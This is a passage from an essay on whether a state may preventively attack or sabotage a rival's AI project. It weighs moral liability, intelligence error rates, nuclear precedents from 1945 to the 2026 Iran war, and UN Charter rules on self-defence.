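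On Vergara's view, B must be certain that A will violate someone's rights, not just that A will finish its system. Finishing the system and violating rights are almost the same if dominance is itself a violation, as the republican argument holds. But if only trampling is a violation, B is much closer to the 5% case than it may realise.

### Why most alarms could be false

Good intelligence can still lead to bad decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 AI project in 20 would yield dominance if left alone, and that B's analysts recognise 90% of the projects that would yield dominance and clear 90% of those that would not. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be as follows.

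| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would yield dominance | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Would not | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms the analysts raise, 95 are false, or about two in three. Harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the dangerous projects do.

The alarm also doesn't show what A would do with its position. If half of all dominant actors would trample their rivals, an alarm has only a 16% chance of identifying a country that would do so. That is still above the 10% threshold in the earlier calculation, so B's ministers might attack, even though about five in six of their attacks would hit a country that would not have trampled anyone.

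Dipert used computer simulations to estimate how many mistakes a policy of prevention can tolerate. Two players repeatedly chose whether to attack. Some players only retaliated, while others also struck when the opponent was about to attack. The preventive strategies often did better, and with some settings they reduced total destruction. But once mistaken prevention went much above 10% of cases, total destruction rose, even if one player kept an advantage. Dipert stresses that the 10% figure is very sensitive to the payoffs, and that the simulations are not conclusive about real wars.

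He takes the result to suggest that a state should be about 90% accurate, which could mean either that it judges nine projects in ten correctly or that nine in ten of its attacks hit a real danger. B's analysts meet the first standard but fall far short of the second. To meet the second without missing more dangerous projects, they would have to cut their false alarms among harmless projects from 10% to about 0.5%.

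A second, equally good source would help a lot. If B acted only when both sources raised the alarm, 81% of the alarms it acted on would be correct, assuming the sources make their mistakes independently. Two agencies that rely on the same defector count as one source. The belief in Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war shows how confident a government can be when it is wrong.

The figure of 1 in 20 is the weakest part of the example. No project has ever produced dominance through AI, so B has no record from which to estimate how often it happens. If the true figure were 1 in 2, nine alarms in ten would be correct. The technical dispute about submarines and missile defences therefore affects how B should interpret its own intelligence, and better spying on A would not settle that dispute.

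### The people in and around a data centre

McMahan's conditions for soldiers apply only partly to A's engineers. Most engineers chose their jobs under less pressure than conscripts face, and a military use of their system was foreseeable. But they will not receive an order to fight. Their part is over once the system works, and officers or officials will decide how to use it. If A's government has no unjust plan, the engineers have not contributed to one and are no more liable than A's soldiers.

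If A does secretly plan to conquer B, the engineers' liability should vary with what they contribute. An engineer who trains the system to find B's submarines has a large share of responsibility for the threat, while one who improves the same model's answers about protein chemistry has a much smaller share, and a guard or a cleaner has hardly any.

An airstrike on the data centre would almost reverse this order. It would endanger the guards, electricians and technicians on the night shift, while the people who designed the system may live hundreds of miles away. But B would be aiming at the machines, and the guards' deaths would be a side effect from which it gained nothing, so the necessity justification is a little easier to meet than in a war against soldiers. Assassinating the leading researchers would target people who bear more responsibility, but B would then be killing as a means,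 and unless the researchers were liable, it would have to save substantially more lives than it took.

Families who live beside the data centre have done nothing to make themselves liable, and neither have the users of its cloud services. The same building may hold hospital records and run payment systems, some of them for people in B or in countries that have no part in the quarrel. If a hospital loses its records during an emergency, patients may die without any bomb having fallen near them. (Whether the law allows attacks on such buildings is a separate matter.)

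B can justify these deaths only by necessity. Suppose a strike would kill 100 people who aren't liable and has a 16% chance of preventing A from trampling B. On McMahan's rule for side effects, trampling would have to kill more than 625 people, which a violent conquest easily might. If the strike also has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills 5 million people, that number rises to more than 600,000. Nearly all of the moral objection to a small strike may therefore come from the war it could start. If A would rule B without killing anyone, B can weigh only its freedom against the deaths.

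### Destroying computation without killing anyone

B could instead corrupt the training run, or wreck the chips in an empty building. Much of the argument changes if nobody dies, because a company can lose its claim to keep a machine running far more easily than its guards can lose their right to live.

Mistakes are also much easier to repair when they ruin a training run than when they kill people. McMahan describes someone who steals insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma. The theft is justified, but the thief still has to compensate the owner. B could likewise compensate the owner of a run it ruined by mistake. If each run cost a billion dollars, B would owe 95 billion dollars for the false alarms in the table, but no payment could compensate the dead. An alarm that is right one time in three might justify ruining a run, but it would not justify killing the engineers.

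McMahan thinks a very strong case can be made for Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. He considers it important to the example that, on his account, there were no illegitimate human targets.

Sabotage is still not a peaceful act. In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer discusses what Walzer calls force short of war and a similar category from Patricia Steck, "pre-war coercion", which ranges from trade restrictions and electronic warfare to targeted airstrikes. Wertheimer objects that such measures get one side what it wants by harming another people, whatever the intention, and that they can start a fight. Steck's category is also too broad for B's purposes, because it groups airstrikes, which kill people, with trade restrictions, which usually don't, at least directly.

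Sabotage usually kills no one directly, but it can still cause deaths. If A's system would have produced a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and sabotage delays it by six months, about 5,000 people will die whom the drug would have saved. Killing them would be worse than delaying their rescue, but B still has to count their deaths. If the run shares its computers with other services, such as a hospital's, B also has to count the patients who could be harmed. B can call the sabotage "non-lethal" only if it has checked what else the computers do.

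Luban's worry about frequency may be more serious for sabotage than for war. Governments hesitate to start wars because wars do so much damage, and they would hesitate much less over a cyberattack that hurts nobody and that they can deny. Wertheimer thinks the best test of a rule about war is whether states that might become enemies could all accept it. B would have to accept a rule that lets A ruin B's training runs based on alarms that are wrong two times in three. B might agree if the rule also required notice, independent review of the evidence and compensation, but A could hardly give notice and keep the sabotage secret.

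### Developers who intend no harm

A might lose control of its system and harm everyone unintentionally, rather than use it against B. McMahan's example of the Conscientious Driver suggests that A could still be liable. A woman is driving carefully to the cinema in a well-maintained car when a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because she chose to do something that carries a small risk of killing an innocent person. He acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

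The developer's position looks worse than the driver's. Its risk may be much larger, it may know this, and the people it endangers can't get out of the way. If the system would cure diseases, the developer does have a better reason for imposing risk than a trip to the cinema, and McMahan thinks that a real moral justification can protect people from liability to defensive harm. But the justification has to hold given the actual facts. A developer who sincerely and reasonably believed that the system was safe would not be to blame, but could still be liable if it wasn't.

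This does not permit anyone to kill the developer's staff. The pedestrian may kill the driver when the car is already heading for him, but nobody may shoot careful drivers in advance just because a few of them will one day lose control. Even when a drunk man is looking for his car, the right response is to take his keys. By the same reasoning, a developer that recklessly imposes a catastrophic risk is liable to have its training run stopped and its chips disabled well before anyone in the building is liable to be killed. The developer's recklessness is a stronger ground for non-lethal sabotage than fear of A's dominance, because the developer is doing something wrong now, whatever A's government intends.

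Another of McMahan's examples might be used to argue for more than that. He imagines a person who is considering a murder and so raises the victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10%. McMahan asks why the victim should have to bear that risk if the only chance to intervene is now. A developer that imposed the same risk on everyone alive would endanger billions of people. But the would-be murderer is culpable in a way that the developer may not be, and he creates the whole risk himself. In a project with a thousand engineers, each contributes a small part of the risk, and most of them could be replaced within weeks.

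The evidence is also poor. Dipert requires sources with a good record, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting when an AI system will cause a global catastrophe. If one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, B can't find out which of them has usually been right about such things. Luban's exception doesn't seem to help either, because the gravity of an accident doesn't come from anything the developer deliberately does to B.

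Vergara's comparison with drunk driving applies to both sides. A reckless training run violates the duty not to impose serious risks on other people, and so does attacking a training run on weak evidence. If B has its own project with the same safeguards as A's, B's engineers are liable to whatever harm A's engineers are.

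## What past preventive attacks achieved

Arguments for preventive attack assume that the attacker can recognise the danger in time and that a strike will remove it. Nuclear history is the best test of both assumptions. Since the 1940s several governments have feared that a rival was about to get the bomb. Some attacked, and others considered attacking but did not.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

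The United States was the only nuclear power until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, thought the Americans should use those years to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 had proposed. He thought they should threaten war and fight if the threat failed, though he expected Stalin to give way. He reasoned, in line with Walzer's second premise, that war was likely anyway and would be far worse once both sides had the bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes a similar logic to Winston Churchill.

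Gentile, writing on American war planning after 1945, says the idea of preventive war was widespread, but that leaders often advocated it cryptically because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews openly called for such a war in August 1950, the government disowned his speech.

In his article *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that quite senior people in the United States took preventive war seriously between 1949 and 1954, when American leaders knew that their nuclear lead was shrinking. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a note to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had ruled this out.

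According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, moral aversion to starting a war was the most important reason for American restraint toward the Soviet Union. The diplomat George Kennan also argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. And it was doubtful that an attack would have worked. In 1949 a committee of American officers judged that the atomic offensive in the war plans would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

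The war that Russell feared has not happened. This doesn't prove that the risk was small, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962. But a preventive war in the late 1940s would almost certainly have killed millions of people.

### China, 1960 to 1964

The American government took more practical steps towards attacking China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Officials feared that Asian governments would move closer to China and that other countries would want their own bombs. But during Kennedy's first two years, nobody in the government thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change.

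In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of options against China's nuclear programme, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called overt force unrealistic but added that Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave way on the issue. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could really reach a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down.

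American analysts mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, largely because every earlier nuclear power had used plutonium in its first bomb. The plant made a uranium compound for enrichment, and China enriched its uranium at Lanzhou. Analysts believed that Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had produced its first satisfactory bomb material by mid-January 1964. That August, they concluded from satellite photographs that China's test site could be ready in two months. They still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China had too little plutonium. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October.

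The Americans knew for years that the programme existed but still misjudged how it worked and when it would succeed. A raid on Baotou might have interrupted the supply of uranium but would have left the enrichment plant standing.

Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had meanwhile examined how a Chinese nuclear arsenal would affect East Asia, which nobody had studied. In October 1963 he concluded that a small arsenal would not change the region's balance of power and that China would remain cautious. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the expectation that military problems would stay much the same, mainly border probes and support for revolutionary wars.

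In a second study, in April 1964, Johnson considered the strike itself. A strike would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know of all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful strike would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, by which time China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground with stronger air defences. He thought other countries might accept force if China had openly flouted a worldwide arms control agreement, but no such agreement could be ready in time. Walzer similarly makes an exception for a state that breaks an agreed limit.

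While running for election in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson in effect decided to accept the Chinese bomb and to slow the programme through trade controls. Robert Johnson's forecast held up fairly well. China has never used a nuclear weapon, and in the border crisis of 1969 it was the Soviet Union that considered striking Chinese nuclear sites. The fear that other countries would follow China was partly justified, since India tested a device in 1974, but Japan never built one.

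### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". The raid, which McMahan finds relatively easy to defend, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The reactor was safeguarded by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which should have made it difficult for Iraq to use it for weapons.

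*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The research drew on material that became available only after the 2003 invasion. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises the research as showing that Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting before the raid and that the reactor was badly designed for making weapons.

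Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that the Iraqi nuclear programme never fully resumed after the attack. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best, because it leaves out Iraq's nuclear work in the 1980s. The 1991 Gulf War stopped that work, and Israel could not have counted on such a war when it attacked.

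A defender of the raid could accept all this and still argue that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb later, perhaps during his long war with Iran. He would then have had a working reactor and French help, which France refused after the attack. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about Iraq's drifting leadership in 1981 can't rule that out, but that evidence counts against Begin's certainty. The raid destroyed a reactor that was less dangerous than Begin said, and it gave Iraq's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb.

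### Iraq, 2003

During the 1991 war, American aircraft heavily damaged some of Iraq's nuclear plants, but others survived, partly because the attackers didn't know they existed. UN inspectors later found and dismantled much of what remained.

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and overestimated them before the 2003 invasion. In October 2002 they told their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

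The United States could have learned more by waiting. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States learned only after a very expensive invasion that the threat did not exist. The case fits well with Dipert's warning that a state which attacks early gives up its chance to discover a mistake.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

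By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% purity. Weapons usually need about 90%, but after a short period of further enrichment the stockpile would have been enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick. Yet American intelligence agencies had consistently judged that Iran was not building a weapon, as Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* points out. Iran was close to a capability and had made no visible decision to use it, which is roughly how B sees A.

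Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack during the twelve-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that were then active and known to inspectors, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). A tunnel complex at Isfahan appears to have escaped serious damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% had been there at the last inspection and was probably still there. He believed there was more at Natanz.

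Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency admitted that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). Inspectors have never visited one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to go the next day, but the bombing began that day. Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is somewhere in the Isfahan tunnels, but nobody has confirmed this.

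President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Trump said the purpose was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. It is hard to see why that would have required a second attack if the first had done what he claimed. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave other reasons, including an Iranian build-up of missiles and drones. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the two sides had not reached a settlement by mid-November.

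The first strikes seem to have stopped enrichment at Iran's known plants for at least sixteen months, longer than many critics expected. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the bombed facilities, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. Tulsi Gabbard, a former American director of national intelligence, had reached the same conclusion in written testimony to Congress.

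On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and that it had also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched material (*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Business Times). Uranium at 60% has already had most of the enrichment that a weapon needs, so a fairly small hidden plant could finish the work. The delay may last for years if Iran has no such plant or can't get the uranium out of the tunnels. Otherwise, it could be much shorter. Nobody outside Iran has enough information to estimate it reliably.

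The attacks may also have changed what Iran wants. Grossi warned in March that continued war might convince some factions in the government that the country needs a bomb, as the Osirak raid seems to have convinced Iraq's leaders. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Both campaigns did follow IAEA findings. The attackers destroyed much of Iran's machinery but lost their best source of evidence about the rest, so any later alarm will be harder to check.

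### What larger comparisons show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that states were more likely to do so when they had already fought the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' code in 2020 and matched the estimate for past violent conflict, which is nearly three times its standard error. The match shows that the calculation was right, but not that past conflict causes attacks.

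All three factors describe a rival that the attacker already has reason to fear, and none is evidence that the rival's programme is close to producing a bomb. If the same pattern holds for AI, B's decision may depend more on its history with A than on what its analysts learn about the training run.

The finding about consequences is harder to accept because it conflicts with what some leaders said. Fuhrmann reports that India dropped a plan in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because officials feared condemnation. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". The data set includes strikes that governments only considered, but fear of the consequences may matter most when a government already has a plan and must decide whether to carry it out.

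In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, since neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. This prediction looks wrong in hindsight, although the case fitted their pattern better by 2025 because Iran and Israel had exchanged direct fire in 2024. They also doubted, rightly it seems, that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, probably had some secret ones, and could replace lost equipment without much foreign help.

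That prediction rested on Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), *Attacking the Atom*, which examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or because the attackers didn't know where the important targets were. Even one known target could take a lot of effort. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, which they believed was the main bottleneck in Germany's programme. British commandos failed in 1942, hundreds of bombs in November 1943 set production back by only a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs had to sink a ferry carrying the equipment away.

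The result for peacetime attacks rests on little evidence. The two researchers counted only two "bolt from the blue" strikes since 1941, both by Israel: one on Osirak and one on the Syrian reactor in 2007. The Syrian strike is the clearer success because it heavily damaged the one plant the programme depended on, and Syria bulldozed the remains. The success of the Osirak strike depends on whether one counts the lost reactor or the weapons programme that followed.

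Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks which delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. Walzer's spectrum of anticipation involves the same conflict. If B waits for the manifest intent and active preparation that would justify an attack, A may already have spread its work over many sites. But B will probably have no evidence that A means any harm if it attacks while the work is still at one site.

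### The missing comparison

Measuring what a strike achieved requires knowing what would have happened without it. Comparing the programmes that states attacked with those they left alone is an imperfect substitute. Fuhrmann's survey describes six countries that were not yet thought to have a usable arsenal when a rival seriously considered attacking their nuclear facilities but did not: China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. All six built nuclear weapons. Of the countries whose programmes were attacked, Germany, Iraq and Syria never built them, and Iran is not known to have done so.

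This record may overstate how well attacks work, because governments choose their targets. Suppose ten weak programmes each have a 20% chance of producing a bomb and ten strong ones each have an 80% chance. If attackers bomb only the weak ones and the bombing has no effect, about two of the bombed programmes will succeed, compared with eight of the others. Something like this probably happened. Israel could stop Syria by hitting one building, while an American attack on North Korea would have risked a major war. The programmes that failed also had other troubles: Germany lost a world war, Iraq lost a war and then had to admit inspectors, and Syria fell into civil war.

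The bias can also make attacks look less effective than they were. If states attack the rivals that frighten them most, their targets may be the governments most determined to build a bomb. A strike that delayed such a government by ten years could look like a failure because it eventually got the bomb.

A full account would include effects on countries that were not attacked. The strategist Matthew Kroenig argues that after the attack on Iran, other leaders must expect that starting an illegal weapons programme could bring a devastating confrontation with the United States. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes him and disagrees. Some leaders may well be deterred, but others may learn to hide and disperse their work, as Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran did after seeing what happened to Iraq and Syria. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a weapons programme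 gives rivals a reason and an opportunity to settle their quarrels by force before it is finished. A government that understands this will also want to finish its programme quickly.

### Lessons that depend on uranium

Attacks on nuclear programmes have worked best where the target needed scarce material that only a few large plants could make. Inspectors can weigh this material, so they know how much of Iran's is missing even though they don't know where it is. B could not weigh a trained model, and A could keep copies of it elsewhere. The Syrian success is therefore a poor guide to what B could achieve by bombing one building. France's refusal to keep helping Iraq may be a better guide, because advanced chips come from only a few suppliers.

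The most reassuring precedent, that the United States could live with Soviet and Chinese bombs, may not apply to AI either. It could do so because it kept its own deterrent and neither bomb made its owner dominant. If A's system really would give it a decisive strategic advantage, B would have no such protection. Russell's and Kennedy's fears didn't come true, but for the same reason, that doesn't show that B's are exaggerated. A might also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which none of the countries struck in past preventive attacks could do.

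The mistakes about intentions and secret work have little to do with nuclear technology, so B should expect to make them too. American analysts assumed that China would build its bomb the way other countries had, and Begin mistook Iraq's drifting nuclear programme for a determined effort to build a bomb.

Delay may matter more in AI than with nuclear weapons, because stopping a leading AI project for sixteen months could change who gains dominant capability first. Delaying China's bomb by four or five years would have changed little if Robert Johnson was right about China's caution.

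## International law on striking first

A strike by B on A might work and still be illegal. The legal analysis starts with the Charter of the United Nations, which binds A, B and almost every other state.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids a state to threaten or use force against another's territorial integrity or political independence. The ban has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1986 that the ban also exists as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The ban would therefore still bind B if it left the UN.

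The adviser then has to say what an armed attack is. Wilmshurst (2005), in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, set out the rules after consulting British lawyers and scholars at Chatham House, a London research institute. On this account, the attacker must use or threaten armed force, and must have both the intention and the capability to attack. Economic damage doesn't count, even if it is devastating, and neither does a computer virus that paralyses a stock exchange. (Many governments have since accepted that a cyberattack can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of bombing.)

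The right of self-defence therefore does not cover everything B fears. A could use its system to ruin B's companies, buy its politicians and outmanoeuvre its diplomats until B no longer governed itself. A republican would call this domination, but Article 51 gives B no right to fight without an armed attack.

B's allies couldn't fight on its behalf either. According to the ICJ, other states may join in self-defence only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. Article 51 also requires a state to report its defensive measures to the Security Council immediately, and the court said that failing to do so may suggest the state didn't believe its own claim. B couldn't report covert sabotage as self-defence while also denying it.

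### The burning of the *Caroline*

In 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River and fired on the Canadian shore. An American steamer, the *Caroline*, brought them supplies. On the night of 29 December, a party from Canada crossed to the American side, set fire to the ship and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died.

The British envoy in Washington called the ship's conduct "piratical". Forcese recounts in *Impasse* that the British produced an affidavit from an American they had captured in the raid. The prisoner said that the rebels owned the boat, and that he had heard its watch tell the company to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men the next day.

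The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing beyond what that necessity required. Britain accepted the test and insisted it had met it. Lawyers have quoted Webster's words ever since, and Walzer considers this limit too strict. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, reports that contemporaries were divided, often along national lines, and that one later historian thought the raid hardly met the test.

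The case has a more basic weakness as a precedent for B, because nobody in A has fired at B. The rebels were already firing at Canada when the British burned the ship, so the British were both responding to one attack and trying to prevent the next.

### How close the attack must be

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may defend itself only once an attack has begun. The ICJ expressed no view on this in 1986, because neither side had raised the question of an imminent attack. Wilmshurst thinks the strict reading differs less from the alternatives than it seems to. Many of its supporters say an attack has begun once an enemy with the intent and capability to attack is at an advanced stage of preparation. On that view, the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor.

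The more common view is that a state may also use force against an imminent attack. Wilmshurst judges imminence by more than how soon the attack would come. A state may act when there is an "irreversible emergency" and any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself. It may consider how grave the attack would be, what the attacker can do, and whether the attack would come without warning.

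B's adviser would stress those two words, since B's last chance to resist may come long before any attack. But delay must leave B unable to counter an *intended attack*, and B has no evidence that A intends one. Wilmshurst says that even possessing weapons of mass destruction gives others no right to strike if the owner has no hostile intent, although the difficulty of judging intent, and the consequences of misjudging it, may affect how imminent an attack seems. A doctrine of striking at threats that have not yet taken shape "has no basis in international law". One reason is that nobody could judge afterwards whether such a strike was lawful, since the threat would never have materialised.

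Daniel Bethlehem, who took part in the Chatham House discussions and later became the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published a looser account in 2012, covering attacks by non-state groups such as terrorists. Under his principles, imminence depends on the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it would continue a pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether the state is likely to have another chance to act with less harm to others. The state need not know where the attack will come or its exact form. Critics objected that he drew the principles from what officials in powerful states say, partly in private.

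The last two factors favour B, since the damage could be enormous and B may have no later chance to act. The others don't help B much, because no armed activity is under way and B can't estimate the probability of an attack without guessing at A's intentions. B would also be applying these principles to a state that has never fought it, although they are meant for groups that are already fighting.

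In its national security strategy of September 2002, the United States went further still. It argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to be adapted to modern adversaries, and that a greater threat made a stronger case for acting first, even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain. This resembles Vattel's rule that the right to avert a danger grows with its probability and size. *The Illegality of the U.S. Policy of Preemptive Self-Defense Under International Law* (2013) concludes that the policy exceeds the right of self-defence, even read broadly. In its formal letter to the Security Council about the invasion of Iraq, the United States itself relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions. Even the 2002 strategy might not cover B's case, because it was about terrorists and "rogue states", and A has a clean record.

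### What A is allowed to build

The 1986 judgment arose from American support for the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and from the American mining of Nicaraguan ports. The United States argued that Nicaragua had armed itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent. In paragraph 269, the ICJ called it irrelevant to rule on this allegation because no rule limits "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except rules that the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. The court said this applied to every state.

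If A may build as many missiles as it likes, it may surely train a model for medicine and economic growth. No treaty in force caps training runs, so A's project doesn't break any general rule of international law merely by being powerful. The court made no exception for nuclear weapons, which already existed when it ruled in 1986. This weakens an objection B's adviser could raise, that the judges were thinking of tanks and aircraft, not of a weapon that might end all resistance.

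The exception for limits a state has accepted matches Walzer's exception for arms races. If A agreed to a cap on training runs and secretly exceeded it, the run would be illegal, whatever A meant to do with the result. B still couldn't lawfully bomb A in response, but it would gain other legal remedies.

Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), finds that the Charter, international criminal law and the laws of war barely restrict four other kinds of military preparation in peacetime: developing arms, placing forces and malware in advance, gathering intelligence, and training soldiers. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) does require its members to check that new weapons comply with the laws of war. But the United States, India, Iran and Israel haven't joined it, only a handful of members publicly acknowledge doing the checks, and it's unclear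 whether the duty covers AI that isn't itself a weapon.

Some preparations can be unlawful as *threats* of force. Lubin gives military manoeuvres and massing ammunition at a border as examples. By the same reasoning, A would break Article 2(4) if it told B to accept its terms or face an attack by its new system. Training the system without making any such demand is much harder to describe as a threat.

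Lubin wants international law to develop rules of just preparation for war, the idea Wertheimer discussed as a philosopher. These rules would probably not help B much, because a state could follow them perfectly and still become dominant. Their main purpose is to stop engineers from designing military systems that would lead to war crimes, such as targeting software that mistakes repairmen for fighters.

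### Reactions to Osirak and Iran

States can change customary law by acting differently and accepting what others do, so the adviser would also check how governments have reacted to preventive attacks.

After bombing Osirak in June 1981, Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. Twelve days after the raid, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Britain's ambassador said, in Webster's language, that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions.

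Resolution 487 also recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to pursue "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. A could quote this almost verbatim to defend its data centre.

Governments reacted much less to Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor in 2007. But Israel didn't publicly admit to the strike until 2018, so before then it made no legal claim that others could accept or reject.

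Israel justified its attack on Iran in June 2025 partly by the danger of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and partly by arguing that the two countries were already in an armed conflict. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and remove the threat that Iran would get and use a nuclear weapon. B cannot argue that it is already in an armed conflict with A, because the two have never exchanged fire.

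An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, defends the claim that the threat from Iran was imminent. Citing Bethlehem, it argues that Iran's earlier missile attack and its leaders' threats entitled Israel to assume that Iran would fire a nuclear warhead as soon as it had one. The assumption of immediate use is the argument's weak point. Even if the argument is sound, it depends on Iran's attack and threats, and B has no comparable evidence about A.

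Other governments disagreed about the 2025 attacks. The G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia, China and many Muslim states condemned the strikes. French President Macron said he shared the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb but that the American strikes had no legal basis.

The justifications for the 2026 war were even harder to fit into Article 51. President Trump's stated purpose was preventive, and the military build-up that Marco Rubio cited is not in itself an armed attack. The United States could veto any resolution condemning it in 2025 or 2026, so the absence of another condemnation like Resolution 487 shows very little about what other states consider lawful. Governments have become more divided about preventive attack since 1981, but a new customary rule would need general acceptance.

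### Measures short of force

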